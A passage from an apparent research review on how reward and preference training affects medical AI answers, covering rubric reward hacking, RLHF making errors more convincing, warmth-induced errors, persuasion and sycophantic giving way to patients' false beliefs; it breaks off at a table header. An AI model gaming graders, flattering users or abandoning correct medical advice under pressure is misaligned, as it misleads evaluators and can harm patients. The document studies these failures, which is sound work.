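If longer and more confident answers score higher, the theory predicts that training will make answers longer and remove hedges. Both effects should increase with more rounds of training or a weaker limit on how far training can move the model from its starting point. The theory doesn't predict that accuracy will fall, because correct claims usually raise the score too.

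How longer answers affect accuracy depends on how reliable the added claims are. If an assistant makes 10 claims per answer, each with an independent 98% chance of being right, about 18% of its answers contain at least one error. If training raises the number to 30 equally reliable claims, that figure rises to 45%, though precision stays at 98%. If the original 10 were its safest claims and the 20 new ones are only 90% reliable, about 90% of answers contain an error and precision falls to 93%. Recall could improve in either case, giving some patients a warning that the shorter answer left out.

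Only experiments can show which of these cases holds. They would need to measure how many points an answer loses for a medical error, how often graders catch one, and how quickly a model runs out of claims it can make reliably.

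## Does rewarding completeness make medical answers less accurate?

Several research teams tested this in 2026 by training small models on rubric scores and then examining their answers. A typical medical rubric gives most of its weight to content that should be present, so it rewards completeness, as clinicians' votes also seem to. These experiments can show how strong pressure towards completeness affects a model, but not how much of that pressure human raters apply.

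### What a generous grader teaches

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, ran the most detailed of these experiments for *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 12,519 medical prompts with AI-written rubrics. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and an AI judge marked whether each answer met each criterion in the rubric.

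One copy of the model trained with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak grader agreed with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 83% of criteria, and the stronger one agreed on 92%.

That gap had a large effect in training. Every 25 steps, the three judges checked the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit. With the weak grader, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%, so by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weak grader, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

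The graders made three kinds of mistake about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated implied information as stated, and accepted a related point in place of the required one. For example, a grader might credit an answer with explaining the bleeding risk of taking warfarin with ibuprofen when the answer only advised against combining them. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls a similar fault "vacuous credit" and reports that explicit checks for the required information improved results on medical tasks.

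Undeserved credit eventually made the model worse on HealthBench, an outside test. The weak-grader model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The strong-grader model reached 0.316 and had lost almost none of its gain by step 450.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on HealthBench with a deliberately flawed grader, which added half a point to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature. Training without the bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but when the bonus rewarded self-praise, the score fell to 36.1.

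Bonuses for particular words or for blessing phrases did less harm (44.4 and 43.2). The model never learned to exploit a bonus for a particular format, so a biased grader doesn't always produce a biased model. Self-praise is a crude version of an authoritative manner, but the self-praise result shows that a reward for self-presentation can outweigh the medical criteria used alongside it.

### Better on the checklist, worse overall

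A better grader can't fix a rubric that leaves out important criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the strong grader to the model it started from. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it.

The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric, both on the experiment's own test prompts and on HealthBench:

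| | Own prompts, before | Own prompts, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

Answers became more complete but less accurate, which is the suspected trade on a small scale. The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where answers also lengthened less. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model there in about 57% of the comparisons that produced a clear winner on both methods.

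The judges were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none, which explains part of the overall preference. That rule is sensible for medicine, but raters who weren't following it might have preferred the longer answers.

The model improved most on criteria that called for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider. It met 60.4% of these criteria, up from 25.6%, but the judges rated its answers slightly less safe than before on the experiment's own prompts.

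### More errors, or less reliable claims?

The fall in factual correctness doesn't necessarily mean that individual statements became less reliable. On the judges' scale, 7 meant no detectable errors, 5 meant one or two wrong claims, and 3 meant three or four. Taken literally, the drop from 4.85 to 4.00 means that wrong claims rose from under two per answer to about two and a half. But the answers also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, so the error rate could have fallen despite the additional errors.

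Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training and compared answers to the same prompt. Answers that met more of the criteria asking for content tended to make more claims (correlation 0.44) and more wrong claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong was unrelated to how many of those criteria an answer met (−0.01). On HealthBench this relationship was also close to zero, although the overall error rate there generally held steady or rose during training.

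Rewarding completeness seems to have added errors mainly by adding claims. The share of claims that are true hardly changes, but the accuracy of the rest of the answer doesn't help a patient who acts on one false claim.

The experiment has two important weaknesses. The researchers trained only one model per setting, so chance differences between training runs could have affected the size of the effect. They also relied on AI judges to decide which claims were false. When they tested the judges on about 3,200 criteria, the judges agreed with medical experts roughly as well as experts typically agree with one another. But that test measured whether the judges could tell if an answer met a criterion, which is easier than spotting a subtle medical falsehood.

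### Rewarding precision as well as recall

If the trouble is that extra claims cost nothing, an obvious remedy is to charge for them. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, kept the rubric but changed the reward. Their method, FORK, treats the usual rubric score, the weighted share of criteria met, as recall (Rec). It then splits the answer into $n$ units of about a sentence each and calculates precision:

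$$\text{Prec}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}N_iC_i$$

$N_i$ is 1 if unit $i$ is necessary, and $C_i$ is 1 if it is factually correct. A sentence must be both to count. The reward combines the two measures:

$$r=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\times\text{Prec}\times\text{Rec}}{\beta^2\times\text{Prec}+\text{Rec}}$$

With $\beta=1$, precision and recall matter equally, and a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. If either measure is zero, the reward is zero.

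The grader decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria. Each criterion is worth one point, split equally among the sentences that help meet it. A sentence counts as necessary if its total points reach a threshold that the grader sets for that answer. Three sentences repeating the same bleeding warning would get a third of a point each, so repetition tends to lower precision.

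Take the two answers for the man on warfarin again, with each statement as one unit and equal weight for the pharmacist's four points:

| | Recall (usual reward) | Precision | FORK reward with $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Long answer | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The long answer scores higher under the usual reward, while the short one scores higher under FORK. However, FORK doesn't account for how dangerous a statement is. Deleting either the four-hour rule or the harmless fact about vitamin K would raise the long answer's FORK reward to 0.62.

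Ryu and colleagues used the same starting model and medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues. GPT-5.4 then compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, without seeing the rubric:

| Training reward | Recall | Precision | Characters per answer | Win rate over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Standard rubric | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
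| Rubric plus two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| OnlineRubrics (adds criteria during training) | 38.7% | 26.8% | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| AI judge's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK, $\beta=1$ | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

FORK's answers were 2.6 times shorter than the standard reward's and kept most of the gain in recall. The paper's abstract reports win rates of 68.0% for FORK and 10.6% for the standard reward, but the results table lists 10.6% for OnlineRubrics and 3.1% for the standard reward.

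On the seven-point scale for factual correctness, the starting model scored 4.90, the standard-reward model 3.77 and the FORK model 4.81. FORK prevented most of the drop in factual correctness but didn't improve on the starting model. Its answers were 45% longer than the starting model's and rated considerably more complete (5.73 against 4.83). At least in this small model, answers could become more complete with almost no loss of rated accuracy.

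Asking for accuracy in general terms did little to improve factual correctness. One version added two criteria to every rubric, requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, but it scored 3.76, the same as without them. The long list of specific criteria probably outweighed these two.

Training a version on an AI judge's overall preference is a form of preference training. The judge compared each new answer with one from the starting model, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together. Answers grew by about half instead of nearly quadrupling, and precision didn't fall. Preference training can therefore limit how much answers grow if the rater treats padding and errors as faults, though hurried human raters may not.

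Some of the damage from the standard reward was so obvious that a developer would probably catch it before release. When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model trained with that reward answered, signed off with "Stay well!", and then started answering again several times. A milder problem, such as an assistant adding a few plausible but unnecessary claims, would be harder to notice.

Ryu and colleagues cite Jhaveri and colleagues (2025), who had earlier used the idea to train models to write clinical notes. Their reward combined precision and recall by checking each claim against the conversation between doctor and patient. This method is harder to apply to patients' questions because no single source contains all the facts a good answer needs. Ryu and colleagues relied on a grader's judgement of medical truth, which correlated only moderately (0.70) with the judgement of stronger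 models.

### When easy points make up for missing advice

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to how rubrics add up points. If each criterion is scored separately, a model can miss the most important advice and make up the lost points by meeting easier criteria.

The researchers demonstrated this incentive before training anything by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Adding an unjustified high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

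The researchers then trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and measured their coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria for each question, the same kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

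One test prompt was "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required it not to bury the referral in a long answer. A parent who stops reading before the referral could come to harm even if every sentence is true, so this kind of failure wouldn't show up in a count of false statements.

The remedy, ProRubric, sorts a checklist into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all its criteria:

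$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$W_k$ is the combined weight of the criteria in group $k$. For wanted content, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer includes it, and for unwanted content, $q_i$ is 1 if the answer avoids it. If any $q_i$ is zero, the whole product is zero. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels its credit if, for example, the answer delays urgent care.

In the warfarin example, one group of criteria, on the danger, could require an answer to advise against the combination, explain the bleeding risk, and not claim that spacing the doses makes it safe. Another, on what to do instead, could require it to suggest paracetamol and give the warning signs. With 5 points per criterion, the groups are worth 15 and 10 points. The long answer fails the first group because of the four-hour rule and scores 10 out of 25. The short answer fails the second because it omits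 the warning signs and scores 15. The two answers tied under HealthBench's method of adding and subtracting points.

The researchers compared several rewards on the 4-billion-parameter model:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Points added up separately | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| The same, with half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
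| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall mark for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely improved accuracy, while changing how the points combined improved it noticeably even though the answers stayed long. Length alone therefore can't explain the loss of accuracy. But the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may be part of the problem.

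Giving each answer one overall mark did as well as ProRubric on both measures, and it is simpler. It also worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. But none of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. Adding one criterion, that the response should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised ProRubric's appropriateness score to 43.1 and the ordinary rubric's from 26.0 to 34.2. This criterion may have worked better than Ryu and colleagues' two general criteria because it carried between a fifth and a half as much weight as the rest of the checklist. Some improvement was to be expected, because the criterion covers nearly the same things as the appropriateness score.

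MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams, measures accuracy rather than appropriateness. Training with the ordinary rubric reward lowered the smaller model's MedQA score from 65.2% to 62.6% and left the larger one's almost unchanged (69.0% to 68.9%). Training seems to have changed the models' written answers much more than their medical knowledge. Exam scores could therefore fail to reflect most of the deterioration that a patient would encounter.

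Ordinary imitation training on high-scoring sample answers had the opposite effect on the smaller model, raising its appropriateness score to 66.3 but lowering its MedQA score to 59.5%. The appropriateness scores come from an AI judge that agreed with physicians slightly less than physicians agreed with one another (agreement scores of 0.62 and 0.65).

### Training on pairs of medical answers

DPO trains a model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, which is closer to the original form of preference training than using rubric scores. Much of the medical research on DPO concerns X-ray reports, where researchers can compare a model's findings with a radiologist's.

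In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model called CheXagent write four reports for each chest X-ray. They used an automatic measure to compare each one with the radiologist's report, then used DPO to train on the best and worst of the four. When they used an AI-based measure called GREEN to choose the pairs and the training settings, average length rose from 55.8 words to 140.2, even though the chosen reports in the training pairs were only about 7% longer than the rejected ones. Most of the extra text was repetition. This is a clear medical example of training magnifying a small difference in length.

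The researchers then chose the training settings with a length-controlled score:

$$\text{length-controlled score}=\frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{length relative to the radiologist's report},\,1)}$$

A report twice as long as the radiologist's has its score halved, while a shorter report gets no bonus. This penalty cut the average report length to 68.7 words without changing the training pairs.

Preference training made CheXagent's reports more accurate. The researchers scored how well the reports identified medical findings using F1, which weighs precision and recall equally. CheXagent's average rose from 47.9 to 51.4 with DPO on pairs chosen by GREEN, and to 53.7 on pairs chosen by a general measure of text similarity. The best related method reached 54.6, a relative gain of 14%. A stronger model, CheXagent-2, improved little. These pairs rewarded agreement with a radiologist, so the result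 shows that preference training can improve medical accuracy when the preferences reflect accuracy.

Other X-ray studies had mostly similar results. *Linguistically-Aligned and Visually-Grounded Preference Optimization for Clinically-Augmented Medical Report Generation* (2026) found that several versions of DPO improved on imitation training across two datasets. In one comparison from *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026), imitating radiologists' reports lowered the F1 score for detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from 0.728 to 0.633. Radiologists don't mention everything they see, and the model learned to leave things out too. Ordinary DPO kept the score at 0.730, and a version adapted to such omissions raised it to 0.743.

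The gains depend on how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one. Researchers often pair an expert's text, as the chosen answer, with a model's text, as the rejected one, and these differ in style as well as content. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) found that direct preference optimization (DPO) then rewards the style. The model gets better at telling the two kinds of text apart, but its clinical accuracy stops improving. A method that focused on medical phrases scored about five points higher on average.

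*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly found that DPO's gains were often indistinguishable from those of extra imitation training. Preference pairs built around specific clinical errors worked more reliably. *MedLLM* (2026) found that DPO made a much smaller text model favour correct answers over incorrect ones much more strongly but barely changed its accuracy. Together these studies suggest that poorly chosen pairs more often stall accuracy than lower it.

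Accuracy can fall sharply on individual tasks, though. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, trained models on more than 8,000 infertility treatment records. After DPO, the share of initial diagnoses that at least partly matched the record fell from 87.5% to 41.3%, while accuracy in choosing a treatment strategy rose slightly, from 73.8% to 75.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect noisy or ambiguous training data, but they did not establish the cause. Because one task can worsen this much, developers should test each clinical task separately rather than rely on an average.

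Liu and colleagues also had doctors compare the imitation-trained model with one trained further by reinforcement learning. The second model had the best average accuracy. Without knowing the source of each answer, the doctors chose the imitation-trained model's answer as best in 51.2% of cases, the reinforcement-trained model's in 26.2% and the original physician's decision in 22.7%. They rated the imitation-trained model higher for reasoning and feasibility, although they found more fabricated content in its answers (18.6% against 15.0%). The researchers call this an alignment paradox, but the model the doctors preferred was less accurate by under half a percentage point (76.7% against 77.1%).

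None of these experiments appears to have trained a model on patients' own choices. The method in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) comes closer to what patients might want. It uses DPO with doctors' original replies as the rejected answers and more soothing rewrites as the preferred ones, but the researchers, not the patients, decided which version was better.

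## Does training for approval, warmth or persuasion cost accuracy?

A soothing rewrite of a doctor's reply can keep the same facts and length, so training on such rewrites changes an assistant's manner rather than how much it writes. This could harm patients in three ways. Training might make wrong answers more convincing without making them more common, make answers wrong more often, or make the assistant give in to users who hold false beliefs, even if it answers correctly when nobody argues.

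If errors became more convincing, the man on warfarin would read a smoother defence of the four-hour rule. If they became more frequent, he would be more likely to be given the rule at all. An assistant that gives way might correctly warn him off ibuprofen, then agree that it's probably fine after he says a friend takes both. These problems need separate tests, because counting errors doesn't show whether they have become more convincing, and a model has to be questioned more than once to see whether it gives way.

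### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes errors more convincing. The study used two small models that are now old. Llama-2-7B picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote short programs. Both models were trained to imitate human work before RLHF.

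For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests, because people checking code tend to run only a few simple tests.

The evaluators then judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program.

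| Task | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward from judgements of arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. Each reading question had only two options, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs.

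The models invented evidence before and after RLHF, but after it the invented evidence was more plausible and the arguments were more consistent. One answer about academic publishing included made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. The programs the models wrote after RLHF were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

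The reading results now look much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment and found serious faults in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The training code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, though the average passage had about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded. In the reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

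Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer Llama model and step-by-step reasoning, and gave the full passage to both the assistant and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so RLHF made this model much more accurate when the truth was available to both it and the reward model.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. The programming result may also be more reliable. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique. They say that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that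 they withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters don't have time to check long sources.

That defence partly holds in medicine. A rater without medical training, or a clinician who spends a minute on two long answers, is in a similar position to a reward model that can't see the passage. But Wen and colleagues' model usually lacked the information it needed to be right, so it could raise its score only by arguing persuasively. A current assistant's training data includes a great deal about warfarin, so being right is usually an easy way for it to score well. The danger is greater when the assistant knows little about a question and raters can't check the answer.

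### Warmer models make more mistakes

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) asked whether friendlier models give wrong answers more often. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the facts. They told it to use the tone of the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to add little length (instructions printed in the 2025 preprint by Ibrahim and colleagues). They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

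The medical test used 500 MedQA questions without their multiple-choice options. The researchers reworded each case as a question from a relative, so "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old", and the models answered in their own words. Warmth training raised the error rate on these questions by 8.6 percentage points on average, or about 43 more wrong answers in 500. This was the largest increase among the four tests, which averaged 7.4 points. The other three covered trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes the worst-affected models and conditions.

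Errors rose further when users revealed something about themselves. Across all the tests, the gap in error rates between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, so warmth training also made models more likely to accept users' mistakes. The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026) uses the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack as an example. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response". Trying coughing first could delay a call for an ambulance.

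Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Nearly all the warm models scored about as well as the originals on multiple-choice knowledge tests and school maths problems, so they don't seem to have forgotten much. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. To check whether any retraining would do the same damage, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Across the test conditions, the cold models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and fell by as much as 13.

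Length doesn't explain the result either. The warm models wrote shorter answers than the originals, averaging 734 characters against 877, and longer answers in this experiment were slightly more accurate. But adjusting for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 points to 7.0. An assistant can therefore become less accurate while its answers get shorter, and correcting for length would not address the problem.

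The study is good evidence that a model's manner can affect its medical accuracy. But the models learned warmth by imitating rewritten replies, not from ratings, so the experiment can't show that training on ratings makes assistants warmer. That is plausible, since patients rate warm replies highly. Commercial developers may also have better ways than imitation to combine warmth with accuracy. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be.

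### Persuasion and the number of claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, trained models directly for persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a policy before and after. The researchers had an AI fact-checker rate 466,769 claims the models made. On a sample, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with professional fact-checkers' ratings.

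One study compared two ways of making open Llama models more persuasive. The first trained the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The second used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The assistant wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and the reward model picked one.

| Method | Change in persuasion | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
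|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| Choosing replies with a persuasion reward model | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |

Choosing the replies most likely to change minds made the models' answers more persuasive and slightly less accurate, without altering the models themselves. Full reinforcement learning on the same reward could have a larger effect, because it can produce replies that the original model would rarely write.

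The persuasive replies worked mainly by including more facts, or things that looked like facts. The researchers gave the models eight strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's morals. Providing a lot of information worked best, and was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used this strategy, it made more than 25 claims per conversation and 62% were accurate, compared with fewer than 10 claims and 78% accuracy under the other strategies.

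False claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, its accuracy fell but it became no more persuasive. Across the whole study, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive after adjusting for the total number of claims. Inaccuracy was probably a by-product of saying more. In the most persuasive setup, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. That is roughly 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9.

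This is worse than the result in the medical rubric experiments, where false claims increased mainly because answers made more claims of every kind. Here the share of claims that were false rose too. One possible reason is that the models were assigned a position to defend, and there may not have been enough good evidence for it. A health assistant answering a question about ibuprofen has no side to defend, so it should be less likely to exaggerate. The risk would be closer to that in the political case if a company rewarded an assistant for getting patients to buy a product or keep to a treatment plan.

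The study also compared two versions of GPT-4o that probably differ only in their later training. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI hasn't published what changed. Both versions were told to persuade, so the comparison doesn't show how either would answer an ordinary health question. It does show that a developer's routine updates can change accuracy a great deal.

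### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A month later, another GPT-4o update became the clearest example of approval training going wrong in a commercial assistant. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, excerpted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

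OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

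A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose that agreeing with a user's false belief loses 1 point on the main reward but gains 2 points on the thumbs-up reward. If the main reward has 80% of the weight, agreeing changes the total by $0.8\times(-1)+0.2\times 2=-0.4$, so training discourages it. If the main reward's share falls to 60%, the total becomes $0.6\times(-1)+0.4\times 2=+0.2$, and training encourages it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real weights.

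The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results and released it. None of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. The user trial was also a poor safeguard, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

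OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. Its account supports the claim that training on approval can make an assistant give way to users. But it includes no measurements of accuracy, so it does not show whether the withdrawn version also got more medical facts wrong when users were not pressing it to agree.

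Chandna and colleagues are sceptical of the reading experiment but accept that training on users' feedback has misled people in practice. They distinguish it from training on the judgements of paid annotators, who have instructions to follow and no personal stake in the answer. A patient who hopes that ibuprofen is safe may give a thumbs-up to an answer that says so, while a paid annotator has no reason to prefer that answer.

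### Giving way on medical facts

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested whether models go along with medical requests that make no sense. For 50 drugs, they asked models to write advice that treated the drug's generic name and brand name as different drugs. A request might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is a brand of acetaminophen. The models could match such names almost perfectly when asked directly, so if they went along with a request, it wasn't because they didn't know the two names meant the same drug.

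GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. A small Llama model complied with 47, and a larger one refused 21. These models are now old, but the remedies are still instructive. When told that they could refuse and reminded to recall the facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave a correct explanation.

Training worked without such reminders. After GPT-4o-mini was trained on 300 examples of refusing illogical requests, it refused all 100 new ones about cancer drugs, up from 12, and gave the correct reason in 79 cases. Its scores on general and medical tests hardly changed. However, the trained GPT-4o-mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the small Llama model with 12, though Chen and colleagues say that training didn't make the models refuse such requests too often.

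Newer models do better but still give in to pushback. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases written in the patient's voice and asked for the five most likely diagnoses in each. Another AI model, playing the patient, then pushed back three times without adding any medical information. In most conversations the patient insisted on a particular wrong diagnosis, which could be similar to the right one, unrelated to it or invented.

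On average, the models adopted the patient's belief in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that belief was close to the correct diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free-tier models behind the two most popular assistants, adopted these close beliefs less often, in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations respectively. Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted an invented disease, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations and Google's open model Gemma-3-27B did so in half.

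Models also often dropped their own diagnosis for a third one that nobody had suggested. The table covers conversations in which the patient's belief was close to the right answer. The accuracy figures are for the exam-style cases only.

| Model | Changed its leading diagnosis | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29.5% | about 12 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.9% | 11.3 points |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.5% | about 12 points |
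| MedGemma-27B | 48.3% | 17.1 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.2% | about 22 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79.2% | 31.9 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.2% | about 22 points |

When the simulated patient expressed only mild doubt, without naming a disease, models changed their leading diagnosis 65.0% of the time on average. High confidence only partly protected against this. MedGemma-27B abandoned diagnoses it had rated 5 out of 5 for confidence in 26.7% of conversations where the patient disagreed, compared with 1.9% of those where the patient asked a neutral question.

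MedGemma-27B and Gemma-3-27B started from the same base model, but MedGemma had extra medical training and gave way much less. Further training can therefore make a model either more or less likely to give way. Size helped less than the choice of model family, since the small Qwen model gave way less than a Llama model about eight times larger. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated 1,425 emergency visits in which patients pressed 19 models for care that guidelines advise against. Individual models gave in between 0% and 100% of the time, and here too size did not consistently predict which ones would, nor did recency or scores on medical tests.

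Real patients may be less persistent than the simulated ones, and they would describe their symptoms less clinically. Manoranjan and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning and did not test the companies' strongest models. They open with a real case, though, from The New York Times. Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia, refused the treatment his oncologist recommended because an AI assistant had reinforced his false belief that he had a rare complication. He relented too late and died of the cancer.

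None of these medical tests compared a model before and after preference training, so they can't show that ratings caused the behaviour. Manoranjan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on preferences rewarded sycophantic answers. That work and the withdrawn update make approval training a likely contributor, but nobody has measured how much of the medical problem it explains.

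### When giving way is right

An assistant that never changed its answer would be dangerous too. If the man mentions that he stopped taking warfarin a month ago, the advice should change. People also sometimes disagree because they are right, and the tests with simulated patients who pushed wrong diagnoses couldn't measure whether models respond differently to good advice.

Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, tested both cases with 308 exam-style questions. They told three models which answer a physician had chosen, and varied whether that answer was right and what they said about the physician. Claude Sonnet 5 got 80.8% of the questions right without any advice. Its responses depended heavily on the physician's claimed record over nine earlier cases, none of which it saw:

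| Claimed record | Its wrong answers corrected by good advice | Its right answers spoiled by bad advice |
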